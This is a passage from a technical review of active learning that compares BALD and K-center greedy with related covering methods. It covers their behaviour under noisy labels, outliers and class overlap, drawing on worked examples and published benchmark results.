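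More recent noise models let the error rate depend on the example. Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025), in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator*, note that hard examples tend to lie close together in the feature space of a pretrained network, in what they call "noise clusters". A selection rule that favors such a cluster will collect many wrong labels from the same region.

In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) link annotators' errors to the classifier's uncertainty. In their framework, label noise can be any function that falls with the annotator's accuracy, a, and rises with the entropy of the classifier's current prediction, e. The simplest version is e(1−a), and in their simulations a label is wrong whenever this value reaches 0.2. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 therefore mislabels every example with an entropy of 0.4 or more. With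 two classes, entropy cannot exceed 0.693, so an annotator with an accuracy above about 0.71 never mislabels an example.

When examples were assigned to annotators at random, entropy sampling did worse than random selection on four of five datasets. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.364 against random selection's 0.404 on heart disease records, and 0.879 against 0.904 on spam emails. Entropy sampling was slightly ahead only on radar signals, at 0.915 against 0.907. The paper attributes the losses to exposure to wrong labels.

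These results look worse for uncertainty sampling than Uy's, but the simulated labeling errors are also much more severe. In Uy's experiment, the correct label is always the more likely one, so enough labels from a difficult region would still show which class is more common there. The weaker annotators in Ahadi and colleagues' simulation get every difficult example wrong, so more labels from them would reinforce the mistake. Their errors also follow the entropy of the same classifier that selects the examples, so entropy sampling chooses the examples they are most likely to get wrong. Uy based difficulty on a separate model, which may find different examples hard.

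Ahadi and colleagues also used real labels from 44 crowd workers, who had sorted 700 music clips into ten genres with an average accuracy of 73%. They fitted a function for the workers' error rate to 589 of these labels, and it rose with the classifier's entropy. Entropy sampling still beat random selection, with an average F1 score of 0.671 against 0.650. The workers had labelled only 9.6% of the possible combinations of worker and clip, so the fitted function supplied most of the labels in the experiment. With that caveat, the result suggests that entropy sampling collects more wrong labels, but that the harm from them can be smaller than the benefit of labelling uncertain examples.

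There is little direct evidence from deep networks. Shafir and colleagues write that label noise is rarely studied in active learning, and *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) reports that studies combining noisy annotators with deep networks are needed but lacking.

### Can one wrong label attract more queries?

According to *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), deep networks are prone to memorising label noise. A memorised error could also change which examples BALD selects next.

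The mislabelled circle on the sheet of paper lies deep among other circles. A network flexible enough to fit its label will predict "cross" in a small region around it. The data don't determine the size of this region, so plausible networks may disagree about the unlabelled circles near its edge. Before the mistake, all ten dropout passes might have given one of these circles a 0.9 probability of being a circle, for a BALD score of 0. If two of the passes now give it a probability of 0.1, its score rises to 0.25. BALD may then use up labels on circles that the network would otherwise have classified correctly.

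This feedback comes from how the network fits its labels, and an exact Bayesian learner does not necessarily show it. The earlier learner, which counts labels at a single input and starts from a flat prior, has a BALD score of 0.0384 after nine labels of one class. If a tenth label contradicts the others, the score is 0.0382, so the mistake gives the learner almost no extra reason to query that input again.

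Marple, Gorsich and colleagues (2020) describe a similar effect in *An Active Learning Framework for Constructing High-fidelity Mobility Maps*, but expect it to help. They wanted to predict how fast a vehicle can cross different kinds of terrain, using simulations that could each take weeks. Their method trains 20 networks on different random samples of the labelled data and selects points where the networks disagree. If each sample is as large as the labelled set, about 37% of the networks are trained without a given wrong label, so the networks are likely to disagree around it. Marple and colleagues suggest that the resulting extra queries would provide evidence for the correct label.

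They tested the method on a known function. With correct labels, it reached a median accuracy of 98.9%, against 95.4% for random sampling. With 10% of the labels wrong, it still outperformed random sampling, but by less. They suggested that the extra queries might explain this robustness but did not measure where the queries fell. Their method also tends to query points far from existing labels, which would limit how many it places around any one mistake. With dropout, all passes come from one network that has trained on the wrong label, so the disagreement between passes would have to arise in another way.

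Whether querying a mislabelled example's neighbours repairs the damage depends on why the label was wrong. If it was a random slip, almost all the neighbours' labels will be correct, and the main harm is the labelling effort used on them. In a noise cluster where 30% of labels are wrong, three new labels would have a correct majority about 78% of the time if the errors were independent. If annotators consistently misread that kind of example, the new labels would repeat the mistake and could enlarge the island of wrong labels.

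Some studies provide evidence for parts of this mechanism. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021), a small network trained on points in a plane had wider bands of intermediate probability around its boundary when 20% of the labels were wrong. Entropy sampling would tend to select points in those bands, but BALD requires several versions of the network to disagree about them, which the study does not show. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) found that the networks in an ensemble memorise wrongly labelled examples at roughly independent rates, so partway through training some have fitted a given error and others have not. But this finding is about the labelled examples, which BALD cannot select again, not their unlabelled neighbours.

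Dropout may weaken the feedback. *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels* (2021) cites a comparison of four methods in which dropout had a "prolonged memorization effect" and the best test performance. If this means that dropout networks take longer to memorise wrong labels, they would also be slower to form islands around them.

Average BALD scores do not suggest a large effect in networks trained from scratch. Shuffling labels on CIFAR-10 barely changed the average dropout score. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), an ensemble's score stayed very low even when 75% of the labels in a small dataset were random, although the paper had predicted some increase because noise makes the boundary more complex. Pretrained networks behave differently. In Toure and Stephens's test, the score changed most for each 1% change in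 average entropy when 10% of the labels were replaced, which was the lowest noise level.

However, an average can hide a local effect. Suppose the average score in a pool is 0.020 and wrong labels raise the scores of 1% of the examples to 0.25. The average would rise only to about 0.022, but those examples could fill every batch.

*Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* (2021) argues that model uncertainty makes BALD likely to select noisy images, but its experiment does not establish this. The experiment changed the labels of the first 5,000 or 10,000 images in an MNIST pool, turning each 0 into a 1, each 1 into a 2 and so on. BALD's accuracy suffered more than that of the paper's own method. But an image's position in the pool decided whether its label was wrong, and BALD selects images before their labels are revealed. Unless the first images looked different from the rest, BALD could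 not have favored them. Its lower accuracy could simply mean that training on the wrong labels did more harm.

None of these studies followed a wrong label to see whether it attracted later queries, so there is no direct evidence for the feedback. A researcher could test it by running dropout BALD twice from the same starting point, with one label flipped in the second run, and counting how many later queries fall near that example in each run. Repeating this with many labels would show whether the feedback occurs, and checking the new labels would show whether the later queries correct the mistake or make it worse.

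## How does K-center greedy choose, and does it withstand outliers and noise?

K-center greedy always picks the example farthest from those already selected. It needs only a distance between any two examples, not the model's predictions. BALD, by contrast, scores the pool with a model trained on the labels collected so far, so a wrong label can change its later choices.

### Covering the pool

The rule comes from the problem of placing facilities, such as fire stations, so that nobody lives too far from the nearest one. In active learning, the labelled examples are the stations, or centers. If S is the set of centers and Δ is the distance, the covering radius is

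r(S) = max_x min_{c in S} Δ(x, c),

the distance from the worst-served pool example to its nearest center. The K-center problem is to add b new centers that make this radius as small as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The greedy algorithm simply labels the worst-served example, recomputes the distances and repeats.

Suppose the pool lies on a line, with points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the learner starts with a label at 0.

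| Greedy pick | Its distance from the nearest center | Radius after the pick | Smallest possible radius with as many new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

K-center greedy selects the isolated outlier at 20 first. Any other choice would leave that point at least 16 units from a center, so 20 is also the best single choice under the objective, and the greedy shortcut isn't at fault.

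The second greedy pick is not the best one. Picking 20 and 4 leaves the point at 2 a distance of 2 from its nearest center, while 20 and 3 would have brought every point within 1. Still, the greedy radius is never more than twice the best possible one. Suppose the algorithm stops with radius r, so that some example is still r away from its nearest center. This example and the b picks are then at least r from one another and from the starting labels, because each pick was the farthest example at the time. Any other set of b new centers must leave at least one of these b + 1 examples r/2 or more from its nearest center, because either one of them is nearest to a starting label, which is at least r away, or two of them share a new center and cannot both be closer than r/2 to it.

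### The core-set bound

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. They measured Euclidean distance between the activations of the network's final fully connected layer. Their justification is a bound on what they call the core-set loss, the difference between the network's average loss on the whole pool and on the labelled part. With probability at least 1 − γ, it is at most

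δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + L√(log(1/γ) / 2n).

Here δ is the covering radius, n is the number of examples, C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the class probabilities can change between inputs. Only δ depends directly on which examples the learner labels, and the number of labels does not appear in the bound. A new label therefore improves the bound only if it shrinks the radius. On the line, a first label at 3 would reduce the radius from 20 to 17, while a first label at the outlier would reduce it to 4.

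The proof considers each example separately but uses the same worst-case distance for all of them. Using each example's own distance would give a tighter bound that depends on the average distance. Suppose there were three examples at each point from 0 to 4 and still only one at 20. Labeling an example at 3 would then leave an average distance of 1.6, compared with 1.9 for labeling the one at 20. The preference for outliers thus comes partly from bounding an average by its largest term. Sener and Savarese tried a related rule, k-median, which labels the centers of clusters, but found it ineffective. They suggest that the random starting labels had already covered the centers and that the rule missed the tails of the data.

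The bound also needs strong assumptions. One is that the network fits every label with zero loss, which Sener and Savarese call "not an entirely realistic assumption". Another is smoothness. They prove that the loss of a convolutional network is smooth, with

λ₁ = α^m √(C−1)/C,

where m is the number of layers with weights and α is the largest total weight, ignoring signs, entering any unit. For the 16-layer network they used, with ten classes and α = 2, this is about 20,000. The loss in the proof cannot exceed about 1.4, so the bound would say nothing unless the radius were below 0.0001. They note that rescaling the weights can make α as small as desired without changing the predicted classes. But it would also push the predicted probabilities towards an even split, and the training loss would no longer be zero.

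For class overlap, the proof's less visible assumption that labels at the centers are certain matters more. The proof sets the loss at a center to zero for every label the center could have had, but training only removes the loss for the label it received. Suppose the pool contains many copies of a few images, and each copy independently gets the first label with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Labeling one copy of each image brings the radius to zero, so the bound implies almost no loss in a large pool. Yet a network that fits those labels would misclassify 32% of the other copies on average. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee where classes overlap or annotators make mistakes.

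### Leaving some outliers uncovered

Sener and Savarese recognised that K-center is sensitive to outliers and proposed a version that may leave a fixed number of examples uncovered. In the line example, a learner that had no labels and could ignore one point would drop 20 and choose 2 as its only center, which would cover the rest within a distance of 2. If 0 were already labelled, the best new center would be 3, and 0 and 3 together would cover the rest within a distance of 1.

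Their algorithm first runs the greedy rule, then searches for a smaller radius between half the greedy radius and the full one. At each step, an integer program checks whether b centers can cover everything except the permitted outliers. However, the lower limit is valid only when the centers must cover every example. On the line, the greedy radius after one pick is 4, so the search would stop at 2 and could miss the solution with radius 1.

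The allowance was also only 0.01% of the unlabelled pool, or five images in 50,000. In the heavy-tailed pool of 100,000 on which exact BALD did badly, this would exempt 10 inputs, while about 700 lie more than five units from the center of the data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the full algorithm was slightly more accurate than the greedy one. The two algorithms differ both in how well they cover the pool and in how they treat outliers, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. Once the distances were available, selecting 5,000 images took about four minutes with the integer program and two seconds with the greedy rule.

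### Overlap and easy regions

On the sheet of circles and crosses, K-center greedy would give the mixed region about as many labels as an unmixed region of the same size. It doesn't use predicted probabilities, so it does not favor points just because the classes overlap there. It would pick few points from the chessboard at the bottom, because the thirty points are close together and one labeled point covers them all until the radius becomes very small. The isolated point near the top would be among the first picks.

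Overlap could still affect the choice through the features. A trained network often separates the classes into clusters, and an ambiguous image may fall in the gap between them. If the labelled examples are at 0 and 10 and the ambiguous one is at 5, K-center may pick it because it is far from both.

Even coverage also means labelling places where the classifier is already right. In the earlier example of 1,000 points on a line, binary search finds the boundary between two clean classes with about ten labels. If K-center starts at one end, its first nine labels divide the line into eight intervals of about 125 points, and the boundary could be anywhere in one of them. Covering takes more labels in higher dimensions. Halving the radius takes about four times as many labels in an evenly filled plane and about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

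Covering the feature space evenly does not produce an even mix of classes. In *Class-Balanced Active Learning for Image Classification*, Zolfaghari Bengar, van de Weijer and colleagues (2021) ran K-center greedy on a class-imbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The chosen images followed the pool's imbalance, and the imbalance grew worse over successive rounds. K-center greedy is thus more likely to select an unusual example than an ordinary member of a rare class.

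### How distances and features change the picks

The distance measure can determine which examples count as outliers. Suppose the only labelled example has the features (1, 0), and the pool contains (10, 0) and (0, 1). The Euclidean distances are 9 and 1.4, so K-center picks the first. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores their length. The cosine distances are 0 and 1, so K-center picks the second. Cosine distance prevents an example from standing out just because its features are large, but it also discards any useful information in their size.

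Ranking by cosine distance gives the same order as scaling every vector to length 1 and ranking by Euclidean distance, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is twice their cosine distance. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) scaled its ImageNet features this way. The factor-two guarantee then applies to the Euclidean distances, but not directly to the cosine distances, which can violate the triangle inequality.

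K-center's choices also depend on how the features were learned. On the sheet, a supervised network might keep only the horizontal position, because that separates circles from crosses. The isolated point near the top would then lie among the points of the mixed region, and K-center would not favour it. Self-supervised features, which a network learns from unlabelled data, might preserve the vertical position and make that point one of the first picks. Annotation mistakes don't affect these features, but they can distort supervised features and therefore the distances between points.

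Poor features can undermine any method based on distance. The accuracy of Yehuda and colleagues' covering method dropped significantly when they replaced self-supervised features with raw pixel values. Sener and Savarese's method had its largest lead when the network also learned from unlabelled images, and they attribute this to better features.

Even good features may have too many dimensions for Euclidean distance to work well, as Zolfaghari Bengar and colleagues point out. If features were independent standard normal numbers, the distance between two examples in two dimensions would average about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 512 dimensions, the number Yehuda and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the average would be 32 and the standard deviation only 1, so the farthest example would be barely farther than the rest. The effect is usually weaker for real features because they have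 more structure than random numbers.

### Covering dense regions first

ProbCover, the method of Yehuda and colleagues, fixes a radius δ and covers as much of the pool as possible, whereas K-center seeks the smallest radius that covers the whole pool. At each step, ProbCover picks the example with the most uncovered neighbours within δ. On the line, with δ = 1 and a label at 0, it picks 3 first, because that covers 2, 3 and 4. The outlier covers only itself, so ProbCover picks it second, once every other point is covered. The method therefore postpones outliers but does not exclude them.

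Its justification is a bound for a classifier that gives each example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour:

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

Coverage is the share of the data within δ of a labelled example. Purity is the share of examples whose neighbours within δ all have the same label as they do. An example can be misclassified only if it is uncovered or lies within δ of an example of another class, so the error is at most the uncovered share plus the impure share. With 60% coverage and 95% purity, the error is at most 40% + 5% = 45%. K-center requires full coverage, and with few labels this takes a δ so large that purity falls towards zero and the bound becomes useless. Like the core-set bound, this one assumes that every input has a single correct label.

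ProbCover chooses its radius δ without labels. It groups the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treats the clusters as classes and takes the largest δ that keeps 95% of the neighbourhoods pure. The results can depend heavily on δ. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) therefore lets coverage fade smoothly with distance, which made its method, MaxHerding, much less sensitive to its settings.

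*Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) introduces TypiClust, which also prefers dense regions. It defines an example's typicality as one divided by its average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. To choose B examples, it splits the data into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus B, then takes the most typical example from each of the B largest clusters that have no label. Without the clusters, it would keep picking near-copies from the densest region. In the first round there are no labels yet, so it picks from every cluster and could still choose an outlier that forms a cluster of its own.

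A classifier that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, a 39.4% improvement over random selection. Much of the advantage disappeared when Hacohen and colleagues took a random example from each cluster instead of the most typical one, so the gain depended on density as well as on spreading labels out.

These methods solve the outlier problem best when labels are few. On CIFAR-10, Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with K-center at three budgets:

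| Labels | ProbCover | K-center |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Better than K-center | Worse than ProbCover |
| 1,000 more, after 1,000 random | Clearly better than random | No significant gain over random |
| 5,000 more, after 5,000 random | Least effective | Better than random |

Hacohen and colleagues explain such reversals with a model in which one part of the data is easier to learn than the rest. In their example, 80% of the data is easy, and the other 20% needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. If error in the easy part falls as e^(−m) with m labels there, extra labels help more in the easy part until the total reaches about five labels, and more in the hard part after that.

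The same study assumes that error eventually falls to zero in both parts, so its advice to move to harder examples doesn't apply to collective outliers that the model cannot learn. But atypical examples can be useful. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) found that a version of TypiClust reversed to pick atypical examples beat random selection at large budgets, though it was not competitive with the best methods.

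### When a wrong label stands for a region

K-center treats an example as covered once it has a label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the points from 0 to 4 on the line are all circles, and the annotator mislabels the one at 4 as a cross. K-center still picks 2 next, and a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps predicting "cross" at 4.

Under uniform noise, K-center collects the same expected share of wrong labels as random selection. But random selection puts several labels in a dense region, so correct labels can outweigh a wrong one, while K-center tends to leave a single label to represent the whole region.

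Noise-Aware Active Sampling, the method of Shafir and colleagues, returns to such regions. It adds a noise filter to a covering rule and repeats three steps:

1. The filter divides the labelled examples into those that look correct and those that look wrong.
2. The covering rule selects a small batch, counting only the examples that look correct as centers.
3. The annotator labels the batch.

In the experiments, the batch size equaled the number of classes. If the filter flags the label at 4, the centers on the line are 0 and 20, so K-center picks 3 instead of 2. The method doesn't send the flagged example back, because the same annotator would probably repeat the mistake.

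One of the filters trains linear classifiers on different parts of the labelled set and flags a label when fewer than half of them predict it. The other adds up, over early training, how far the score for the recorded label exceeds the highest score for any other class. Wrong labels tend to have low totals. Both filters rely on the other labels to show what is plausible, which could be a problem for K-center because a correctly labelled outlier has few labelled neighbours. Either filter may flag it, and K-center may then request another label from the same remote group.

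Shafir and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet with 64,000 training images, replacing 20%, 50% or 80% of the labels at random. They also tested it with errors that followed a trained network's confusions, at reported rates of 40% for CIFAR-100 and 20% for the ImageNet subset. They repeated each experiment five times and measured budgets by the expected number of correct labels. For example, when half of the labels are wrong, it takes 800 labels to get an average of four correct ones for each of 100 classes.

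Most of the tests used ProbCover as the covering rule. In the K-center test, on CIFAR-100 with 50% random noise, adding the filter improved accuracy even though the classifier trained on all the labels, including those the filter had flagged, so the gain must have come from choosing different examples. ProbCover also improved when a perfect filter replaced the real ones. When Shafir and colleagues gave both versions of ProbCover the same number of training labels, the gap narrowed but in most cases did not close.

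The evidence is weaker for human errors. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which people had mislabelled 40.2% of the images, the best variant beat ordinary ProbCover by only a small margin. That variant gives less weight to regions around suspect labels so that it doesn't keep returning to clusters of mislabelled images. To show that such clusters exist, Shafir and colleagues used an image's 20 nearest neighbours to predict whether its label was wrong, and were right about 65% of the time. They compare this with 50% for evenly spread errors, but always guessing that the label is correct would be right about 60% of the time, so the errors may be only loosely clustered.

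The filter estimated the noise rate incorrectly on a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites, where about 38% of the labels were wrong, so the researchers had to supply the rate themselves. The classifier did better when it also trained on the suspect labels. A practitioner would need some carefully checked labels to estimate the noise rate.

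## Which method did better in direct comparisons?

In January 2026, Wang and Wang compared BALD and K-center greedy by having each select signals from the same pools, and each method did better on one of the two datasets. They attributed the difference to overlapping classes and noise. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and other comparisons of the two methods point to several different causes.

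### Radio transmitters

Their classifiers told transmitters apart, even those of the same model, by the traces that small manufacturing flaws leave in every signal they send. Training had three stages. First, an encoder learned features from unlabelled signals through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one signal and different features to other signals. Next, the network trained on the labelled signals with a loss that combined this contrastive objective with ordinary classification. Finally, either BALD or K-center greedy with cosine distance selected more signals to label for further training.

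The first dataset contained ADS-B signals, which aircraft broadcast to report their positions. Wang and Wang started with 128 labels and added 128 in each round. The second dataset contained WiFi signals from 16 radios of the same model. For that dataset, they started with 64 labels and added 64 in each round.

K-center did best overall on the aircraft signals, ahead of an earlier method that also used contrastive learning. BALD did worse there than a conventional convolutional network, but it did best on the WiFi signals. Wang and Wang show the accuracies only as curves and mention no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable the gaps are.

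They illustrate their explanation with a drawing of two classes and describe the WiFi classes as having clear boundaries. But they did not measure or vary overlap or noise in either dataset, or examine which signals BALD chose. It isn't obvious that 16 identical radios sending the same kind of frame are the easier case. A simple check would be to train the classifier on every label. If it then rarely confused two aircraft, overlap could not be the main problem.

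The printed formula for the BALD score applies entropy to the encoder's feature vectors, although BALD requires class probabilities. Entropy is defined for numbers that add up to 1, which features need not do. If the program applied −Σ z log z directly to non-negative features, doubling every feature would double the score, so the rule would favour signals with large features. If the program first rescaled the features to add up to 1, the score would measure disagreement between dropout passes about the features, which can occur even when every pass predicts the same aircraft.

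Wang and Wang also describe dropout only in the classifier, which comes after those features. Every pass would then produce the same feature vector, so every signal would score 0. The program probably calculated the score differently, perhaps from class probabilities as usual. Until it is clear what the program calculated, the result on aircraft signals is weak evidence about BALD itself.

Even if the program computed BALD correctly, one other possible explanation is redundancy among the selected examples. Hu and Mussmann also warn of this when a batch consists of the highest-scoring examples, as it did here. A receiver may well record many similar messages from one aircraft. In *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements*, BALD's average accuracy on photographs of house numbers fell from 85.1% to 81.2% when the pool contained 5,000 repeated images, and to 76.9% with 10,000. A simpler uncertainty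 rule lost only 2.5 points with 10,000 repeats. K-center avoids exact copies because a copy of a selected example is at distance 0 from it.

The first model may also have been too poor to guide BALD. Wang and Wang do not say how many aircraft the data contained. If there were dozens, 128 labels would give each only a few examples, and some might have none. K-center could still use the features from the first stage to spread out its choices. BALD could also have selected remote signals even without class overlap, as it selected remote points in the heavy-tailed pool where even a near-exact score did worse than random selection. Finally, Wang and Wang report testing the weight between the two training losses only on the WiFi data, so the training may have suited that dataset better.

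They describe no random selection within the same three-stage training, so the comparison with the conventional network is hard to interpret. In *An Empirical Study on the Efficacy of Deep Active Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that on CIFAR-100, randomly chosen labels combined with training on unlabelled images raised average accuracy by 8.0 points over ordinary training. The best selection rule without the unlabelled images raised it by 2.2 points. K-center's lead over the conventional network could therefore come entirely from the training. BALD's result is more informative, because it had the same training as K-center and still did worse than the conventional network. That suggests its choices were worse than random ones, but confirming this would require a random baseline with the same training.

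### Questions about pictures

Karamcheti and colleagues' study of visual question answering gives the fullest diagnosis of a failure, because they included random selection in every comparison and then examined what each method had chosen. Their eight methods were random selection, least confidence, entropy, entropy averaged over dropout passes, BALD with ten dropout passes, and three versions of K-center, which many papers call core-set selection. One version measured distances between questions, one between images, and one between the model's combined representations of both.

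The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a large pretrained network. Two datasets were small, one with a pool of 5,000 questions about sports and the other with 4,000 about food, and each had 20 possible answers. The other two were VQA-2, with a pool of 400,000 questions and 3,130 possible answers, and GQA, with 900,000 computer-generated questions and 1,842 possible answers. The runs began with 5% to 50% of the pool labelled and added 10% each round.

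No method consistently beat random selection. Least confidence was slightly ahead with one model on the two small datasets, but that model's results also varied most between training runs. On VQA-2, labelling the second half of the pool raised accuracy by only two percentage points.

To find out why, the researchers drew dataset maps, a technique from earlier work. They trained a model on the whole labelled pool and, after every pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to each example's correct answer. An example's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation. If the probability rises from 0.2 through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.9, the confidence is 0.58 and the variability is 0.26, which indicates that the model learned the example gradually. If the probability stays at 0.05, the confidence is 0.05 and the variability is 0.

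The hard-to-learn examples in VQA-2 had low values for both. The researchers called an example "impossible" if its confidence was below 0.25. Random selection chose these examples in proportion to their share of the pool. The active learning methods chose a large proportion of them early and turned to easier ones only as the impossible ones ran out. The preference varied in strength, and on the food questions BALD chose examples from across the map.

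BALD can give a high score to a question that the model never learns to answer, even if the question has low variability on the map. Variability on the map measures only how much the probability of the correct answer changes during training, while BALD measures how much dropout passes disagree across all possible answers at one point in training. With thousands of possible answers, each pass can assign high probability to a different wrong answer while the probability of the correct one stays close to zero.

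The removal test provided more direct evidence. Deleting half the pool made active learning two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. Karamcheti and colleagues deleted the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability. This could also remove easy examples, because an example that the model learns at once has almost no variability and therefore a low product. If 25–30% of the pool was unlearnable, at least 20% of the pool must have been deleted for some other reason. Deleting easy examples probably doesn't explain the result, because it should help random selection most, which would otherwise have used labels on them.

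Karamcheti and colleagues also explain why core-set selection failed. The method selects unlearnable questions because they differ from the labelled examples. The model then fails to learn useful features from them, so similar questions still look different and the method selects more. K-center would pick few points from the chessboard on the sheet of paper because they are tightly packed, but unlearnable questions may be spread out in feature space. For example, questions that require reading text can involve a shop sign, a bus or a T-shirt, and these images may lie far apart even though the model lacks the same skill for all of them.

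The test of K-center was weakest on VQA-2, however. A full run would have taken up to nine days, so the researchers compressed the features and updated the distances only once every 2,000 selections. Between updates, the method takes the examples farthest from the old centers, even if they lie next to one another. For example, if the only labeled point is at 0 and the pool has points at 5, 19 and 20, the method would select 20 and 19 without an update, while the full algorithm would select 20 and 5. The researchers ran the full algorithm on the small datasets, where it still did no better than random selection, but those pools contained fewer hard examples. The study shows that K-center doesn't reliably solve the problem, but it doesn't show how the full algorithm would perform on a pool in which a quarter of the examples are unlearnable.

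The study supports part of Wang and Wang's account, since BALD did select examples that were hard to classify, but class overlap was only one of the difficulties. Asking what is on a shelf that holds several objects is a real case of overlap, because more than one answer is correct. Other questions were hard because they required reading, but these have a single correct answer that a more capable model could learn. The removal test deleted both kinds together, so it cannot show which did more harm.

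### Image benchmarks before 2025

No method consistently did best in older benchmarks on standard image collections. Li and colleagues tested 19 methods, five of which also trained on unlabelled images, and ran each five times. The table gives the average gain over random selection, in percentage points, for BALD with dropout and for K-center.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy with all labels | BALD | K-center |
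|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 97.68% | +1.18 | −1.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 92.15% | +1.48 | +0.95 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 99.33% | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66.78% | +1.55 | +2.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 55.81% | −0.34 | +0.57 |

BALD did better on the two datasets with ten classes, and K-center did better on the three with more. Class overlap does not easily explain the traffic-sign result, because a network trained on all the labels was right more than 99% of the time. The number of classes fits the pattern better, perhaps because BALD's early models have learned too little about some of them. But there are only five datasets, they also differ in other ways, and K-center's lead over BALD was always below one point. Least confidence, a much simpler rule, beat random selection on all five.

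*Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreements* also found that BALD did better than K-center on three datasets with ten classes. BALD's average accuracy over the learning curve was 86.5% on MNIST against 80.5% for K-center, 85.1% against 79.1% on the house numbers, and 67.6% against 58.9% on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes K-center's poor results to its preference for examples at the edges of the data. A method that selects the centers of clusters also doesn't use the model's uncertainty, but it reached 87.9%, 85.0% and 71.8% on the same datasets, which supports this explanation. The paper's table has no results for random selection, and its test with wrong labels didn't include K-center.

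A more careful study suggests that differences of one or two points can easily be due to chance. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, trained 25 models per method, with five training runs on each of five starting sets. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labelled, average accuracy was 82.2% for random selection, 82.3% for K-center and 81.8% for BALD. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 49.0%, 48.5% and 48.9%. No method differed significantly from random selection, although Li and colleagues cite the paper as showing that active learning is much better.

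Better training made far more difference than the choice of selection method. When Munjal and colleagues added random image distortions and averaged the network's weights over training, random selection reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels. Without these techniques, it had reached 82.6% with 40% of the labels.

In the same study, the researchers tested label noise by shuffling the labels of 10% or 20% of the newly selected CIFAR-10 images in each round. With ten classes, about a tenth of the shuffled labels would still be correct by chance. The table shows accuracy with 40% of the images labelled, averaged over three runs.

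| Labels shuffled | Training | Random | BALD | K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Standard | 78.5% | 76.9% | 78.1% |
| 20% | Standard | 72.9% | 74.1% | 73.4% |
| 10% | Improved | 88.6% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| 20% | Improved | 86.9% | 85.9% | 85.7% |

BALD scored higher than K-center in three of the four conditions, which would be unexpected if noise hurt BALD in particular. But the differences are too small to support a ranking. The paper reports two different accuracies for random selection with 20% of labels shuffled under standard training, 70.0% and 72.9%, and that gap is larger than any difference between methods in the table.

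The noise in this test was also unrelated to difficulty, whereas Wang and Wang's explanation is about noise concentrated on the examples that BALD prefers. Uy varied which examples had noisy labels, but only for margin and random sampling. Neither experiment shows what happens when BALD collects more wrong labels than K-center.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

On one benchmark in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), K-center beat both BALD and random selection. A quarter of the way through labelling, accuracy was 54.9% for K-center, 54.4% for BALD and 53.9% for random selection. At the end, it was 64.0%, 62.8% and 61.9%. Least confidence and margin sampling both finished at 63.4%, above BALD. Class overlap was probably not the main reason for BALD's lower accuracy, because it should have affected those two methods at least as much, since neither is designed to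 separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. Redundancy within each batch was probably not the main reason either, because BatchBALD, which was designed to reduce it, reached only 63.1%.

Other recent benchmarks cover only part of the comparison. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on recognising animal sounds, each method chose up to 500 recordings to label in each of four subsets, 50 at a time. K-center had a mean average precision of 0.460, averaged over the learning curve, compared with 0.390 for random selection. Mean average precision measures how well the classifier ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. K-center was the best of four baselines, which also included margin sampling and TypiClust. BALD was not among them, so the result doesn't show whether it would have done poorly on these recordings.

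Results on medical images are less favourable to K-center. Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, tested nine methods, again without BALD, on four kinds of image. They set a target accuracy for each dataset, fitted a curve to the first 30% of the labelling run and used it to forecast how many labels each method would need to reach that target. The table shows the forecasts for three of the methods.

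| Images | Random | K-center | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound | 684 | 1,456 | 518 |
| Brain MRI | 1,800 | 1,351 | 880 |
| Skin lesions | 4,151 | 3,731 | 2,195 |
| Breast ultrasound | 265 | 316 | 209 |

K-center needed fewer labels than random selection on two datasets and more on the other two, including more than twice as many for fetal ultrasound. Entropy sampling needed the fewest of the three on every dataset. Because experts often disagree about medical scans, this may suggest that ambiguous images don't generally make uncertainty a poor guide. But Machnio and colleagues did not measure ambiguity, so these datasets may contain less of it than one would expect.

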